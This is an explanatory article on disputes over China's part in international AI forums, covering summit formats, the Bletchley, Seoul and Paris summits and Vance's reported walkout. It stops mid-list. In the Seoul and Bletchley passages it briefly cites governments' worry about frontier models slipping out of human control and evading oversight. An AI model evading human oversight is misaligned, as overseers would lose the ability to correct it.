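# Disputes over engaging China in international AI forums

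## How governments meet about AI, and why China's place is disputed

Since 2023 governments have discussed the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in a growing number of international forums, including summits, United Nations meetings, clubs of allied states, and direct talks between the United States and China. They disagree about whether China, and authoritarian states more generally, should take part. In the best-known episode, US Vice President JD Vance reportedly left a dinner at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 around the time a Chinese vice premier spoke. Several disputes are behind such episodes, and which ones can arise depends a good deal on the type of forum and the legal weight of the text under discussion.

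### Kinds of forum

An invitation-only summit has no fixed members. The main example is the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. One government volunteers to host, chooses the guests, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of the closing text. At New Delhi in February 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host in 2027, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss have since chosen AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy and safe use of AI as their two themes. They expect companies, researchers and civil society groups to attend as well as governments, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). REAIM, a series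 of summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, also depends on a host's invitations.

All 193 member states have a seat at the United Nations, so China needs no invitation and no government can exclude it. A state that objects to another's presence can vote against a text, send a junior official or stay at home. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked there for a process that puts people at the centre.

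In a club, the existing members decide whom to admit. The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, with the European Union taking part, and does not include China. When a group like this, usually democracies allied with the United States, meets without its rivals, diplomats call its members "like-minded states". Other clubs include both the United States and China, such as the G20 of large economies and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 members also include Russia and Japan. China has also begun to build its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

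Technical standards bodies get far less press coverage. The members of the International Organization for Standardization are national standards institutes, one per country, and the Chinese institute participates on the same terms as the American one. Committees of engineers, many of them employed by companies, draft the standards, and the national institutes vote on them.

In two-party talks, each government picks only its own delegation. Often there is no joint text, and each side publishes its own account, called a readout, which can differ a lot from the other's. After the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke by telephone with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 11 November 2026, the State Department reported that they had covered denuclearisation and a possible meeting with Russia's president. The Chinese account mentioned neither, as VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress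 on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Scholars and former officials also meet without their governments, in meetings called track 2 dialogue, or track 1.5 when serving officials join them.

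When a host chooses the guests, the choice is political. An invitation signals that a government's consent matters, and the host's allies and rivals both notice. It also affects the text, because each added guest can reject the draft. Leaving China out makes the negotiation easier, but the resulting document does not commit the world's second AI power. Guests also make a political choice when they decide whether to attend. Trump did not attend the 2025 APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea, and Xi used the occasion to promote WAICO, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

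### Declarations, treaties and standards

Most AI summits end in a declaration, which the Department of Justice Canada defines as a generally non-binding written instrument that sets out principles and may have political or moral force. Conferences approve declarations; strictly speaking, states do not sign and ratify them. Newspapers still write that a country "signed" a summit declaration when its government let the host list its name. No court will hold the government to the contents, so a government that withholds its name avoids very little legal obligation, and its reasons are more often political.

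A treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it. A state usually joins by first signing, which announces its intention, and then ratifying, which creates the obligation. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how slow this process is. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation with 46 members, drew up the convention and calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The first signed when the convention opened in September 2024, and the European Union ratified about twenty months later, in May 2026. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and any country may join, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

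A technical standard specifies, for example, how to test a system or what records its maker should keep. Firms follow it voluntarily until a law, a contract or a public purchaser requires it, and then it can constrain them more than any declaration. Governments rarely argue over standards in public, partly because standards bring leaders little publicity.

### China's position in AI

China matters to all of these forums because its AI developers are second only to American ones and trail them by months. Estimates of the gap in 2026 vary with the measure used. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capability score, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

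The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months. CAISI (2026) traced the difference to the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The second result is arguably more trustworthy because developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen.

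CAISI is not neutral, however. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts to secure American leadership in AI. The technology site The Decoder pointed this out in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and cited an independent index that shows the American lead over China holding roughly steady, whereas CAISI's chart shows it widening.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it. A government cannot recall such a model once thousands of people have copied it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead found a smaller lag in cyber tasks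 than overall for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched the model overall with an American one six months older, but in cyber tasks with one only four months older.

In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, briefly seemed to close the gap with American models altogether. It beat the strongest of them in front-end coding on the ranking site Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset overnight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, then found the model well below the newest frontier systems at cyber tasks. Both results can be true, since they measure different skills. Later reporting leans towards a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*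 projected a gap of up to nine months, citing tighter limits on renting advanced chips and better defences against copying, but measurements made during 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI work only as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian replied in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington and got no clear answer.

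China also faces accusations when it takes part in these forums. Critics say its government uses AI for mass surveillance, which The Straits Times lists alongside military use as a potential flashpoint for China and the United States. On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, as Digital Watch reported in *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Accusations of technology theft now centre on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, which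 Beijing resents.

### Three objections

When a government stays away from a meeting or withholds its name from a text, it may be acting on any of three objections.

- The objection to presence: China, or any authoritarian state, should not help to write rules for AI, whatever the rules say. Those who hold this view may distrust Beijing's promises, or may not want to lend it respectability. A different guest list would satisfy them.
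- The objection to content: the company is acceptable but the wording is not. Redrafting can meet this objection. The APEC declaration of 2025 mentioned neither multilateralism nor the World Trade Organization, unlike the previous year's, and analysts whom Dawn cited saw Washington's views in the result.
- The objection to international governance as such: no international body should make rules for AI, even one full of friends and with a text to everyone's taste. Neither a new guest list nor a new draft would help. Dawn reported in 2025 that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

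A government can hold more than one of these objections at once, and it can state one in public because another would sound worse. For example, it can blame China to avoid admitting that it dislikes all common rules, or complain about a text's drafting to avoid criticizing another participant. In practice, though, holding one objection doesn't always mean holding the others. The American administration that opposed regulation by international bodies agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI directly with Beijing, which a strict objection to China's presence would have ruled out.

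A list of the countries that endorsed a declaration doesn't show why others declined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country hosts forty governments, including China's, and proposes a declaration in which each promises to report serious AI accidents to a common office within thirty days. Thirty-six endorse it, including China. Velmark refuses because it will not appear on a list with China. Tarsia has no objection to China but thinks thirty days is too short. Corland believes that no foreign office should collect such reports from anyone. Lowmere has just dissolved its parliament, so its delegate has no authority to agree to anything. The host publishes only the thirty-six names, so outsiders can't see that the other four had different reasons.

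Telling them apart would require the drafts, the ministers' statements, or a second meeting under changed conditions. If another host offered the same text a year later without inviting China, Velmark would endorse it and Corland still would not. Tarsia would endorse it only if thirty days were changed to ninety. Real cases rarely allow such a clean comparison, because governments and their policies change between meetings.

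### Timeline of the main forums

| Date | Meeting or text | Kind of forum | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit on military AI, The Hague | Summit | Host's guests |
| May 2023 | G7 begins its work on AI rules at Hiroshima | Club | G7 members and the EU |
| November 2023 | AI summit, Bletchley Park | Summit | Host's guests |
| May 2024 | US-China government talks on AI, Geneva | Two-party talks | The two governments |
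| May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | Summit | Hosts' guests |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention opens for signature | Treaty | Any state, on the treaty's terms |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Summit | Hosts' guests |
| February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | Summit | Hosts' guests |
| July 2025 | China proposes WAICO | New organisation | States that join |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | Summit | Host's guests |
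| February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi | Summit | Host's guests |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI governance, Geneva | United Nations | All member states |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement, Shanghai | New organisation | States that join |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, Washington | Two-party talks | The two governments |
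| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet again, Shenzhen | Two-party talks | The two governments |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | AI summit, Geneva | Summit | Host's guests |
| 2028 (planned) | AI summit, United Arab Emirates | Summit | Host's guests |

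## The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits: Britain invites China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit in the AI series in June 2023, and his government held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended. An allied government, a former prime minister and some of Sunak's own MPs objected to Britain's decision to invite China.

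### The invitation and its opponents

Japan was the foreign government whose objection reached the press. In the summer of 2023 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing Japanese and British government sources, reported that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan had told the British it would not support this. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed the story. According to Nikkei, Japan wanted the G7 to reach some consensus on AI before anyone brought China into top-level discussions. Japan held the G7 presidency that year and had started the group's work on AI rules at Hiroshima in May. Huw Roberts's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, also counted Japan among the detractors.

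Cui Hongjian, of a state think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that Japan really wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion, but he was guessing at its motive. Japan's reported position was about the order of the meetings, and Japan attended the Bletchley Park summit alongside China.

*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, shows that specialists also disagreed about whether China should attend. It lists three possible drawbacks of including China. Other states and organisations might lose enthusiasm for the summit, the participants might quarrel more and achieve less, and people might not talk freely about some subjects with Chinese officials in the room. It says smaller side meetings would partly solve these problems.

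James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September. The timing was awkward because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security rows with China that the British radio station LBC mentioned. Cleverly argued that the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

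An MP then asked what assessment the government had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The technology department's answer of 17 October, published in the UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeated Cleverly's sentence almost word for word. It added that the risks of frontier AI, such as misuse leading to biological or cyber attacks, were international by nature, so inviting China was in Britain's interest. It did not describe any assessment. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, went further and wanted China there for the "safety of species", as City AM's *UK minister* put it.

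On 26 October, a week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of control. She also thought the invitation pointless, since nobody sensible would expect China to keep to any agreement made there. She cited as a precedent the 2020 decision by Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. By 2023 Dowden was deputy prime minister and due to chair one of the summit's sessions.

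Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the Conservative Party, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China made Britain look weak (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). In 2021, in a dispute over the treatment of the Uyghurs, the Chinese government had imposed sanctions that barred him and several other British parliamentarians from entering China.

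Truss and Duncan Smith objected to China's presence, but not all of Beijing's critics agreed. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on China, called the invitation broadly good news. He worried that Chinese officials would "see what everyone is up to" and then go their own way, but he thought it worse to shut them out before the conversation had started. Cui expected Britain to benefit from the same exchange by learning about China's progress and how it sets its rules.

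Sunak answered his critics in a speech on the day of Truss's letter. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He admitted he could not be completely certain the Chinese would come.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session on 1 November. He offered to talk to all sides about regulating AI and to help draw up a global framework, and described China's approach as "people-centred", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", as Reuters reported. That principle bears on the American export controls on chips, although Wu did not mention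 them in the remarks Reuters quoted.

The Chinese delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI and for an international mechanism with universal participation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. It also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier.

On the same day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both China and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

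The most important passage concerns "frontier" AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some specialised systems, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced current models. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve. The governments named two sources of substantial risk. People might misuse a system on purpose, or they might lose proper control of it because its behaviour does not match what humans intended (a failure of alignment). The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation.

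In their strongest words, the governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of these models. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He got both Washington and Beijing to accept the word "catastrophic", though the governments attached no probability or date to the danger.

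China and the United States each accepted language that suited the other. China endorsed passages on human rights, fundamental freedoms, privacy and transparency, principles that its critics accuse it of violating at home. The United States endorsed an "inclusive" global dialogue, work through existing international forums and help for developing countries to build AI capacity, which were close to what the Chinese delegation had asked for.

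Neither side had to give up much. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which protected both Chinese censorship rules and the American reliance on companies' voluntary promises. They left out democracy, state surveillance, military AI and the chip trade, where agreement would have been hardest. The declaration also omitted Wu's phrase "equal rights".

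The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation. They also put "tools for safety testing" and building public-sector expertise on their common agenda. China therefore accepted the principle that frontier models should be tested. The declaration did not settle who would run the tests or who would see the results, and a smaller group took up those questions the next day.

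### The second day's testing agreement

The British had planned the second day for like-minded countries, and Forrest and Devlin reported a week beforehand that Chinese officials would not be invited to it. On 2 November Sunak announced what he called a landmark agreement with "like-minded governments and AI companies" to test new models before their release, Reuters reported.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union as participants in a plan to test frontier AI models. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral AI, none of them Chinese. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for risks to national security, public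 safety and society. Where they could do so securely, they would share the results with other countries where the model was due to be deployed. They would also exchange staff and work towards common testing methods. Britain contributed a new AI Safety Institute, a public body that would run such tests.

Like the declaration, the testing agreement is not binding. Much of it lists things that governments "plan" to do, "as appropriate". But it does assign tasks, which the declaration did not.

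The participants intended to work with governments that had "aligned interests", a description few of them would have applied to China. Opening their evaluation work to China would also have been hard in practice, even on friendly terms, because testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon reveals information that a rival state would want. The participants said they would seek to cooperate with more countries but did not name any.

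Accounts conflicted over whether China took part in the second day. Reuters first reported that Chinese representatives were not included. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). Britain had not listed China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph.

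Both accounts may be right. British ministers chaired three roundtables that day besides Sunak's session, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises them without recording who attended. Wu could have joined one of these and missed the testing session. This is conjecture, but it would fit the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), according to which all the countries at the summit welcomed a report on the state of AI science, to be led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan.

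Official explanations are scarce. Dowden came closest on the first day, when he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join", but he was speaking generally and did not mention the testing plan. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. When reporters asked about Wu's absence from the public events, the Chinese ministry referred them to the British hosts. It also would not say why China had not agreed to the testing plan.

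The other explanations are speculation, and Reuters presented them that way. Britain may have wanted to show a united front. Protocol may also have played a part, since Wu was junior to the others at a meeting attended by the American vice president, Kamala Harris. It is unclear whether Britain ever offered China the testing text, so China may not have refused it.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and again divided it into a smaller meeting and a larger one. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and digital ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. China did not join the leaders' meeting but sent a representative to the ministers' meeting.

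The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, naming safety, innovation and inclusivity as joint goals and supporting cooperation between AI safety institutes, which later formed an international network. The same eleven participants had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. In effect, Sunak's second-day group had become the leaders' session, and China was outside it from the start.

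China's absence from the ministers' text is more revealing, because China attended their meeting. According to the list published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, twenty-seven countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not. The ministers agreed to work on common thresholds beyond which a frontier model would pose severe risks without mitigation, for example by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight.

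China's absence from the Seoul list does not by itself show that it opposed cooperation on AI safety. Brazil and Ireland, which had also backed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing too, and Ireland is unlikely to oppose such cooperation. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia adopted the statement, so its support was not limited to American allies.

Neither the Chinese government nor the two hosts appear to have given a public reason for China not endorsing the Seoul ministerial statement. China may have disliked the idea of thresholds, which come closer to regulation than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was one of 16 firms that made voluntary safety commitments at the same summit, including a commitment to set thresholds for severe risk, and a Chinese company would probably not have done this against its government's known wishes. Alternatively, Beijing may not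 have wanted to endorse the sequel to a leaders' declaration that others had adopted without it the day before.

### What the invitation achieved

At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China, and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China agreed to a text.

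The summit could not settle whether Truss was right that China would not keep its word, because the Bletchley Declaration sets no deadline, requires no reporting and creates no body to check compliance. It is hard to see how China, or any other country, could break it. China's absence from the Seoul statement was not a breach, because the governments at Bletchley had promised only to continue cooperating "as appropriate".

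The problems that GovAI's experts feared were mostly small. Harris came, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and all the governments represented agreed a declaration on the first day. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought that Sunak had got through the controversy at home (Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*). The experts' worry about frank discussion seems to have been better founded, but the British dealt with it by holding a smaller session on the second day.

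The benefits were modest too. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, called China's part in the summit significant but saw open questions about its cooperation with the United States. China and the United States had now accepted in writing that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, accidental or deliberate, and other governments could hold them to that description. Both had also welcomed Bengio's report without promising to act on its findings. The group of eleven took on the practical work of testing models and sharing results. Those governments could have reached the same agreement if China had not attended, so inviting it probably did not lose them the testing plan, but it did not bring China into the plan either.

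## The Paris summit: Vance's reported walkout and the unsigned declaration

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not endorse their statement. At the next summit in the series, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, China endorsed the declaration, and the United States and Britain declined. On the first evening, JD Vance reportedly left a dinner at the Élysée, the French president's palace, around the time that the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, spoke. Vance's departure and the American refusal to sign are weak evidence of a single protest against China's presence. The reports of the dinner are brief and disagree about when Vance left, and most of what Washington is likely to have disliked in the declaration had little to do with China.

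### Zhang's visit and Macron's offer

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris, a far more senior official than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley Park. Zhang sits on the Communist Party's Political Bureau, which has about two dozen members, and he came as Xi Jinping's special representative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 7 February that he would travel at the host's invitation (*President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). France had been courting Beijing for some time. The two governments had issued a joint statement when Xi visited France in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*.

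Zhang spoke on the Monday, the first day. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he called on other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He offered Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution. The state broadcaster CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) is almost the same, except that it has Zhang inviting everyone to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, while Xinhua has him inviting software developers to a different Shanghai conference later in February. Both summaries make the speech sound mild, and neither quotes him on the United States, chips or export controls.

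French President Emmanuel Macron met Zhang the same day. According to Xinhua, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative, said that France upheld its "strategic autonomy", a French phrase for making its own decisions without deferring to allies, and wanted more dialogue and cooperation with China. Chinese readouts like this one tend to make the other side sound warm. But Macron had also said at the summit that Monday that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China, according to an analysis published by Worldcrunch.

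Chinese scholars took part in the side events. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, debated open-source AI with Yoshua Bengio, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. A Chinese association for AI safety also held its own official side event, which the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University describes in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

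### The dinner at the Élysée

Macron hosted a working dinner that Monday evening, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was among the guests, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025* (Sanger, 2025) records that Vance's motorcade drove into the palace at 8:26 pm. David Sanger of the New York Times was the pool reporter that day, following the vice president on behalf of the other journalists and sending them his notes.

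The account of the walkout comes from Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner, according to *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, the Turkish site Harici's summary of a story in the British newspaper The Telegraph. Vance reportedly left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". Seux said that Vance had clearly taken the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism".

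The Worldcrunch analysis, published the day after the summit closed, gives a different order of events, in which Vance stood up and left the room "just before" Zhang took the floor. The writer names no source and does not claim to have been there.

The order of events limits what Vance could have been objecting to. If Seux is right, Vance heard the beginning of the speech and may have left over what Zhang was saying about trade and the UN. If the other version is right, he can't have been reacting to Zhang's words, but may have been unwilling to listen to a senior Chinese official at all. In either case, he may have had some other reason to leave.

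Seux is the better witness, since he was in the room, but his account has passed through at least two newsrooms and probably more than one language. Harici's report of Vance's speech the next day has him saying that partnering with certain regimes "will never work in the long run", while American outlets have "it never pays off in the long term". The meaning is the same, but the difference suggests that the exact phrases in Seux's account also deserve some caution. The two accounts may describe moments only seconds apart, for example if Vance got up while Macron was introducing Zhang. That is a guess, and nobody has published a minute-by-minute account that would settle it.

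The pool reports do not settle this point. Sanger did not follow Vance inside or report when Vance came out. He filed his last note of the day at 9:11 pm, 45 minutes after Vance arrived.

Vance's only recorded remark about the dinner is in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* (Sanger, 2025). Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post, who took over from Sanger that afternoon, entered a room where Vance was already talking about the dinner with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Modi called it "a very good get together", and Vance agreed that it had been "very nice". Politicians usually say something of the kind when they know reporters are listening, so the exchange is weak evidence against a dramatic exit. It does suggest that neither man wanted to make an issue of the evening.

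Neither government seems to have confirmed, denied or explained the departure. The White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025) covers the two men's lunch at the same palace on the Tuesday. It lists trade, the war in Ukraine and French-American work on AI models as their subjects, but does not mention the previous night's dinner. The Chinese accounts do not mention the dinner either, and they contain no praise of trade or the UN. Xinhua may have left that praise out, or it may have summarised a different speech that Zhang gave earlier in the day, in which case there is no official summary of his dinner remarks.

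| Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did the dinner take place, with Vance there? | Established, from the United Nations and the pool notes of Sanger |
| Did Vance leave around the time Zhang spoke? | Reported by a guest (Seux) and by an unsourced analysis in Worldcrunch |
| Did he hear any of Zhang's speech? | Disputed between those two accounts |
| What did Zhang say at dinner? | Seux's brief description only |
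| Why did Vance leave? | Unknown; Seux gave his own interpretation |

Several motives could explain a walkout. Trade was causing tension that week, and by Tuesday Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, had issued what Sanger called a blistering statement on steel tariffs. Vance's government was also at odds with the UN. It had withdrawn from the World Health Organization and was boycotting the Human Rights Council. Zhang, though, need not have meant his praise of the UN as a jab at Trump, since its secretary-general was at the table and praising it would have been an ordinary courtesy. Vance may also have just wanted to rest. He had landed that morning with his wife and children after a flight that Sanger described as cramped, and he had a major speech to give the next day.

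Vance flew to Paris three days after Beijing announced that Zhang would attend. Whether or not he walked out as reported, he did not object to China's presence strongly enough to stay away from the summit.

### Vance's speech

Vance took the stage at the Grand Palais at 10:50 on Tuesday morning, after Macron and Modi had spoken. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that he said his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he described as the title of an earlier conference. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) identified four priorities in the speech. The administration wanted American AI to be the world's gold standard, regulation to stay light, AI to be free of ideological bias, and workers to gain from its growth.

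Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Journal (2025), carrying an Associated Press report) and complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Newsday (2025)). He said he hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference and promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Fox News (2025)). Harici interpreted that last phrase as a reference to content moderation, the removal of posts from online platforms, which would make it another complaint about rules in democracies.

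None of this depended on the dinner. An Associated Press preview carried by Fortune (2025) on the Monday had said that Vance was expected to push back on European efforts to tighten oversight of AI. He did not reject international rules altogether, but made a demand about what they should contain. He said that being the leader did not mean the United States wanted to go it alone, and that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it.

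Vance also said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". He added that some "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said his administration would block such efforts, "full stop". The quotations come from the transcript excerpt in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

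He then promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, which quotes this, reports that the Biden administration had limited exports of advanced AI chips to some EU member states and that European officials were pressing the new administration to reverse that. This made the promise awkward for his audience, because some of the allies he was asking to help guard American technology could not freely buy it themselves.

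Vance then warned "our international friends" that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term". CBS News noted that he never named China or DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models were then making headlines. But his examples, "from CCTV to 5G", left little doubt that he meant China. Chinese firms are large suppliers of surveillance cameras and telephone network equipment, and Liz Truss had cited Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks as a precedent in 2023. Sanger also heard several warnings to China in the speech.

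Vance's examples, cameras and 5G equipment, are things governments buy, so they concern trade, dependence and espionage. In the quoted passages he did not tell anyone to stop inviting China to summits, as Truss had, or to refuse to sign declarations alongside it. Worldcrunch's analyst nevertheless read the warning as a reply to Macron, who had said the day before that he wanted to work with China. That reading is plausible, and if it is right, "partnering" meant much more than buying equipment. Macron could fairly answer that he had proposed dialogue, but Xinhua reported that he had also proposed cooperation.

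Newspapers mostly treated Vance's messages to Europe and China separately. The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* reported that he warned European allies against over-regulation and China against using AI to tighten its grip on power. The Los Angeles Times headline, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), mentions only Europe.

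### The declaration

Officials had finished almost all of the declaration before the dinner. On 7 February, EU member governments received the text that leaders were due to adopt, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Apart from small edits, it differs in one sentence from the final version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). In the earlier text, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in the final one they only took note of discussions in other international forums. Who asked for the change is unknown.

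The governments listed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that do not
- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- letting innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs and labour markets
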